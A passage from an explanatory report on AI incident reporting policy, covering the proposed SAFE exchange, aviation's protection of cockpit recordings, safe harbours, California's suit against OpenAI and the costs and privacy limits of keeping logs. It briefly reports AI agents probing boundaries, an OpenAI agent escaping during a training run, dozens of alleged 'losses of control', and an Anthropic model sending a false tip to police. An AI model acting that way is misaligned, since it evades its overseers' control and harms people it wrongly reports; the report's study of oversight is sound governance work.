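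Industry has proposed its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) lists Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face among the companies that worked on the draft, which opened for comment on 4 August. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would warn anyone affected, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly in different organisations, and publish advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* adds that no single company would control the exchange's findings, and that it might also publish reusable tests. Developers could use these tests for assurance by running them before releasing a new agent.

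Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails to cross it. Near misses are also the easiest to withhold from a voluntary scheme, because they have no victim who could reveal them.

### Learning and blame

The exchange's backers want to focus on learning rather than blame, and aviation is the usual model. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, cited aviation when he proposed an international pilot programme for AI incident reports. Aviation protects some of its evidence so that people will keep supplying it. US law forbids the NTSB to release audio from cockpit voice recorders, although the agency publishes transcripts. Spokane Public Radio's *The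 NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban to a 1988 crash. The crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits shortly before take-off, and the release of the tape embarrassed the pilots and their airline. Pilots who expect the public to hear everything may say less, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

In 2026 the ban became harder to enforce. The NTSB had published spectrograms, pictures of the frequencies in a sound, from the cockpit recording of a UPS aircraft that crashed in Louisville. A man who said he knew nothing about audio used AI to turn them back into sound in about ten minutes, and other people posted their own versions online. The agency temporarily closed the public files of all its investigations, then restored most of them but kept 41 under review. Anyone who withholds a recording but publishes a detailed analysis of it runs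 a similar risk that others will reconstruct the recording.

Courts can get evidence despite these protections. US law keeps the NTSB's reports on causes out of lawsuits for damages, but a judge can order the disclosure of cockpit audio, under restrictions, if the transcript is not enough for a fair trial. Investigators can therefore write frankly, and injured people can still establish the facts.

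The same reasoning applies to some AI records more than others. The possibility that a court will use a recording may make a pilot speak less freely, but it does not change the score that a detector gives a pedestrian. Except for privacy, the case for protecting machine logs is therefore weak. It is much stronger for interviews, engineers' messages and reports written after an incident. A company that fears lawsuits may still log less, which is a good reason for the law to set a minimum.

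Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that companies hesitate to report incidents candidly because the details that help prevent the next incident could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Those details may include what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson also pointed to the detailed reports it had published. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.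 But IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public and admitted more than 80 to investigators. If these allegations, which no court has tested, are right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of the known cases, and officials with legal powers learned of the rest.

Some reporting systems keep the two uses separate. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots because it has no power to punish them, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine safety-critical industries and treats whether reports should go to a regulator or to a body without such powers as one of the main design questions. GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would legally protect developers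 that report early and candidly.

A workable safe harbour would probably protect the report and leave the logs open to the courts. Developers could then explain a failure without creating evidence against themselves, and victims would still have access to the facts. Without a safe harbour, companies have reason to follow the advice in National Law Review to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. That can keep the findings out of court, but it may also keep them from other developers who could use them.

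### The case against recording more

The 50 shuttles produce 1,800 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, so keeping six months of it would take about 330,000 terabytes of storage. At an assumed price of $5 per terabyte a month, that would cost about $1.6 million a month. Storing the detector's input images for the same period would cost about $15,000 a month, and storing the object lists would cost less than $200. Cost is therefore a good reason not to require operators to keep all raw data, but it is a weak reason to let them discard what the model received.

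When preserving copies of frontier models, theft may be a greater concern than storage cost. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up only 2 terabytes, but each additional copy also has to be protected.

Privacy is a stronger objection, because an agent's log can contain its users' emails and data protection law generally requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary. Organisations could delete ordinary logs on a schedule and suspend deletion after an incident, but this works only if somebody notices the incident before the logs are deleted. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach in May. Deleting logs after 30 days could have destroyed the evidence in both cases, while the AI Act's six-month minimum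 would have preserved it.

Companies also worry about trade secrets, because logs can reveal how a product works and where it is weak. A law can require a company to keep records without requiring it to publish them, and can limit access to investigators bound to secrecy. Outside researchers would still be unable to check the company's claims, as they are when the description in a crash report is redacted.

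The most practical objection is that nobody will read the extra records. Uber hardly looked at its videos of operators, and even an automatic alarm may achieve little. According to California's complaint, when an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run in September, the company detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

Current reporting deadlines do little to make developers read their logs sooner. The 15 days in California's law and in Article 73 begin when the developer learns of an incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs can report later after an incident than one that checks them daily. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring daily automatic checks.
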